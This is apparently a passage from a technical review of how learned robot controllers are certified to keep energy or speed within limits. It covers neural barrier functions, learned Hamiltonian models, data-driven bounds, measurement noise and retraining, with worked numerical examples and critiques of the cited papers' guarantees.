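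For machines with several uncertain parameters, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, require the energy to fall under every extreme combination of the parameter values. This is enough if the equations of motion are linear in the parameters, because the energy's rate of change for any values in between is a weighted average of the rates at the extremes. The pendulum's equation is not linear in the length, so the parameters would have to be $g/l$, $1/(ml^2)$ and $b/(ml^2)$. In simulations with randomly varied parameters, the resulting controllers kept a Segway safe in every run and a two-dimensional quadrotor safe in 83 percent of runs. The training enforced the condition only at sampled states, and the researchers acknowledge that the remaining violations may require a smaller certified set.

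*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* reports a full proof for one type of error. The verifier α,β-CROWN certified a neural pendulum controller against an unknown extra torque of up to 25 percent of the commanded torque, which covers a motor that delivers anything from 75 to 125 percent of its command. Retraining the controller and the energy function together increased the area of the certified set from 6.0 to 8.1 rad × rad/s. The proof would not cover an error in the pendulum's length, which changes the motion even when the commanded torque is zero.

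If a parameter varies during operation, the energy function can depend on that parameter. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains such functions, but current verifiers do not directly support the condition that defines their sublevel sets. The paper's evidence comes from a search for counterexamples and a million simulated trajectories.

### Energy functions learned from data

A network can also learn the energy function from recorded motion. The *Hamiltonian* of a machine is its total energy as a function of position and momentum, and Hamilton's equations derive the motion from it. In *Robust and Safe Autonomous Navigation for Systems With Learned SE(3) Hamiltonian Dynamics*, Li, Duong and Atanasov (2022) used three networks to represent the inverse mass matrix, the potential energy and the effect of the motors. Their program integrates Hamilton's equations over a short interval, compares the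 result with the recorded motion and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. Because Hamilton's equations are built into the model, its energy changes only when the motors do work, even if the model fits the recorded motion poorly.

The main tests used simulated drones with four and six rotors. For each drone, the researchers recorded 18 one-second flights, took the mass and the potential energy as known, and learned the rotational inertia and the effect of the motors. Multiplying both learned quantities by the same constant leaves the predicted motion unchanged, so the flights determine the rotational energy only up to a constant factor. This doesn't matter for a level computed from the learned function, because its critical level changes by the same factor. A limit stated in joules, such as one derived from a contact force, needs the true scale.

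The researchers treat all the model's errors together as an unknown force and torque of size at most $\delta_d$. Their energy function $V$ has a small added term of the same kind as the pendulum's $0.05\,\omega\sin\theta$. With $z$ measuring the distance from the target state and $k_1$, $k_2$, $k_3$ and $k_\gamma$ positive constants, it satisfies

$$k_1z^2 \le V \le k_2z^2, \qquad \dot V \le -k_3z^2 + k_\gamma\delta_d^2.$$

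So $V$ falls wherever it is above

$$c_1 = \frac{k_2k_\gamma}{k_3}\,\delta_d^2.$$

The analysis is valid up to a second level $c_2$, and every level between $c_1$ and $c_2$ gives an invariant set. In the experiments, $c_1 = 2.2$ and $c_2 = 8.8$. A cap of 20 on the drone's momentum determines $c_2$ and limits the 6.77 kg drone to about 3 m/s. Since $c_1$ grows with the square of $\delta_d$, doubling this error bound would raise $c_1$ to 8.8, the same as $c_2$, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

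A *governor* uses these levels to keep the drone away from obstacles. It moves a target point along the planned path, and the drone's controller steers towards that point. The governor slows the target as $V$ approaches the highest level at which the drone is sure to avoid the nearest obstacle, and stops it if $V$ reaches that level. Both drones crossed a simulated warehouse with $V$ always below that level.

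To test robustness, the researchers replaced the learned model with the true one and added random disturbances, using seven bounds from 0.001 to 30. The six-rotor drone did not collide with anything in these tests. But random disturbances are a milder test than real model error, because they largely average out, while a wrong inertia has the same effect every time the drone repeats a manoeuvre. The theorem also requires a value for $\delta_d$, which the researchers assumed instead of deriving it from the flight data.

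Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, derive error bounds from data with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an error band to each prediction. They use separate bands for the two parts of the proof. If the learned kinetic energy at a state is $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, their filter requires

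$$\mu + \lambda\sigma \le K_{\max},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets the width of the band. This ensures containment, which is uncertain here because the limit applies to an energy that nobody knows exactly. A second band covers errors in the predicted motion and ensures invariance. If each band may fail with a probability of 5 percent, the whole guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90 percent.

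That figure measures confidence in a model of one machine, not the share of runs that stay safe. If the real energy lies outside the band, the same machine may break the limit repeatedly. Leung and Paré tested the filter on a mass on a spring. *Data-Driven Boundary Control of Distributed Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for systems spread out in space, but assumes the probability that its error bound holds.

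Some methods leave the model's accuracy out of the proof. In *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026), the learned energy determines which inputs cannot push the learned trajectory across a level. Without an error bound, this guarantee does not extend to the real trajectory. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, need only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and command. Their safeguard had no violations on the Safety Gym benchmark, and they state that they do not analyse how accurate the simulator is.

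### A velocity controller certified from measurements

Many industrial robots have a built-in velocity controller that accepts a desired speed for each joint. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, certified such a controller on a UR5e arm without a model of the arm. For two joints, they recorded the difference $\dot e$ between the actual and the desired velocities, and trained a network to find a function $V = \dot e^\top P\dot e$ that satisfies

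$$\dot V \le -\lambda V + \varepsilon.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ allows for noise. From 99 training samples they obtained $\lambda = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0274$.

The inequality lets $V$ settle at $\varepsilon/\lambda$, about 0.0055. With the learned $P$, the earlier formula for quadratic functions gives a remaining tracking error of up to 0.26 rad/s in one joint and 0.29 rad/s in the other. An engineer would have to keep the commanded speeds that far below the speed limit.

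The researchers then checked the inequality on 499 new samples. Their bound on the true violation rate is

$$\frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $k$ is the number of violations among $m$ samples and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 99 percent confidence they report 7.39 percent, which corresponds to three violations. The second term alone contributes 6.8 percentage points, so even a perfect test would not have brought the bound below that, and a bound of 1 percent would take about 23,000 samples without a violation. The formula is also loose. An exact binomial calculation for three violations in 499 gives about 2 percent.

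Even a 2 percent bound on the violation rate is much weaker than invariance, which allows no exceptions. The inequality may fail on some trajectories, and the bound does not limit how badly. The bound also applies only to initial states drawn from the same distribution as the test samples, with joint velocities chosen at random between 0 and 1. A heavier payload or a different pattern of commands could change the rate. The paper states at one point that the system is safe with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, but its derivation supports only 99 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 7.39 percent.

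In a final experiment, Shen and colleagues used the result in a filter that keeps two wrist joints out of forbidden positions. A setting $\alpha$ determines how quickly the filter lets the joints approach the boundary, and the theory requires $\alpha < \lambda$ so that the velocity controller can keep up. The joints stayed out of the forbidden regions at all four tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 4, but they entered them slightly at values of 10 and above when the filter made no allowance for $\varepsilon$. The experiment did not test a speed limit.

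### Errors in the measured speed

A filter can only act on the speed it receives. If the measured speed may be wrong by up to $\delta$, a wheel must keep its measured speed below $\omega_{\max} - \delta$, which lowers the energy level by

$$J\omega_{\max}\delta - \tfrac12J\delta^2.$$

For $J = 1$ kg m², a limit of 4 rad/s and a speed error of 0.2 rad/s, the energy level falls from 8 to 7.22 J. An error of 5 percent of the speed limit therefore lowers the level by about 10 percent.

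The pendulum needs this full margin only at the bottom of its swing. If the angle is accurate, the engineer can keep the 8 J level and require

$$\tfrac12(|\omega_{\text{meas}}| + \delta)^2 + 9.81(1-\cos\theta) \le 8.$$

Near the turning point, the same error amounts to only 0.02 J. But if the sign is wrong there, a torque meant to brake the arm can speed it up instead.

Errors of this size are realistic. Cristofaro and De Luca (2021), in *Reduced-order observer design for a robotic manipulator*, explain that robot joints usually carry encoders, which measure position, and that noise can cause large errors when velocity is computed from successive positions. If each angle is off by up to 0.0001 rad and the readings are a millisecond apart, the computed speed can be off by 0.2 rad/s. Using readings ten milliseconds apart reduces this to 0.02 rad/s, but the result is an average over that interval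 and lags behind sudden changes.

Noise matters most at the boundary, where a small change in the reading produces a large change in the command. For the wheel with the 2 N m motor and a filter with $\gamma = 50$, the filter allows far more power at 2 rad/s than the motor can use, so an error of 0.05 rad/s doesn't affect the command. At 4 rad/s, the same error changes the estimated energy by 0.2 J and the permitted power by 10 W, or 2.5 N m of torque, so the filter can switch between full drive and full braking from one reading to the next. With $\gamma = 10$, the permitted torque changes by only 0.5 N m.

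The Franka experiments in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* reduced this noise by capping how fast the measured velocity could change between readings, at 20 percent above the robot's documented maximum acceleration. The cap limits the size of the noise without delaying the reading during ordinary motion, but the reading would lag if a collision accelerated the arm more sharply. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), which covers learned controllers on real robots, reports a different lag. Its filter uses a smoothed estimate of outside forces, and the paper names the estimate's delay when a foot hits the ground as a likely contributor to violations of the joint-velocity limits.

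Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, change the filter's condition so that it tolerates wrong readings. For the wheel's kinetic energy, and leaving out friction, their version is

$$u\omega \le \gamma(K_{\max} - K) - \gamma_1|\omega| - \gamma_2\omega^2.$$

The two new terms demand extra braking, one part constant and one part proportional to speed. A wrong reading does harm only through the wrong torque that it causes. If that torque error $d$ is at most $\gamma_1$, the original set stays invariant. If it is larger, the energy exceeds the limit by at most

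$$\frac{(d-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2\gamma}.$$

With $d = 0.5$ N m, $\gamma_1 = 0.3$, $\gamma_2 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 10$, the excess is at most 0.01 J. The engineer can build the filter without knowing the measurement error, but needs to know it to work out which guarantee applies. Increasing $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ helps only up to a point, because the command then depends more steeply on the reading, so the same measurement error causes a larger torque error. The theory also assumes that the motors can supply the extra braking.

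The researchers simulated a Segway with tilt $\phi$ and angular velocity $\omega$. The safe set, $3\phi^2 + 2\phi\omega + \omega^2 \le 1$, limits the angular velocity to 1.22 rad/s. They chose the measurement error so that the Segway always appeared safer than it was. With an error of 0.2, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the new filter kept it inside.

Another approach, in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), is to keep the estimated state in a smaller set, chosen so that the true state must lie in the original set. Each new measurement corrects the estimate, and near the boundary these corrections can make the filter switch rapidly. In the paper, allowing for larger corrections than necessary reduced the switching.

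The drone study had no such allowance. Its safety margin stayed positive with typical errors of 0.02 m/s in speed and 0.14 degrees per second in rotation, but Li, Duong and Atanasov found that it sometimes became negative when they tripled the noise.

### Retraining a verified controller

Retraining changes the closed loop but not the energy function, so containment still holds but the engineer has to prove invariance again. The old proof may still hold after some changes to the network's output. At 4 rad/s, the wheel with the 2 N m motor is safe for any torque up to 0.8 N m. If the verified network outputs 0.5 N m at that speed, retraining can raise its output there by up to 0.3 N m without invalidating the proof.

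*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea of leftover room to the network's parameters. It starts from a safe controller and computes a range for each parameter such that every network within these ranges chooses a safe action in every critical state. If a training step takes a parameter outside its range, *SafeAdapt* moves it back to the edge.

SafeAdapt was tested on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, by training a controller on one layout and then retraining it on another. After ordinary retraining, the controller still chose correctly in 88 percent of the critical states of the old layout, but the share of safe trajectories fell from 100 to 10 percent. A few wrong choices can make most trajectories unsafe if they lie on the controller's usual path. A common method that discourages changes to important parameters kept 60 percent of trajectories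 safe, and SafeAdapt kept all of them safe. With all three methods, the controller learned the new layout perfectly.

The guarantee covers only the old task, so it is of little use if someone retrains the controller because the machine now carries a heavier load. The method also requires a finite list of states. For a speed limit on a continuous machine, the verifier would have to prove the energy condition for every state and every permitted set of parameters at once.

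### States outside the training data

A proof over a box covers every state in it, so unfamiliar states in the box don't endanger a verified controller whose model is accurate. A learned model makes such states dangerous, because its errors are usually largest where data are scarce. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes how a learned controller may exploit these errors and choose commands that only appear good.

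Kang's remedy is a function that resembles an energy function but is built from the density of the training data. Its value at a state and action reflects the highest data density that the machine can stay above from then on. Keeping the value below a threshold therefore excludes even states that are common in the data if they lead inevitably to rare ones. A network has to learn this function from the same data, so it can be wrong in the same places, and the guarantee weakens as its errors grow. The threshold also needs tuning. In simulations of a hopping robot, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, and a strict one left it standing still.
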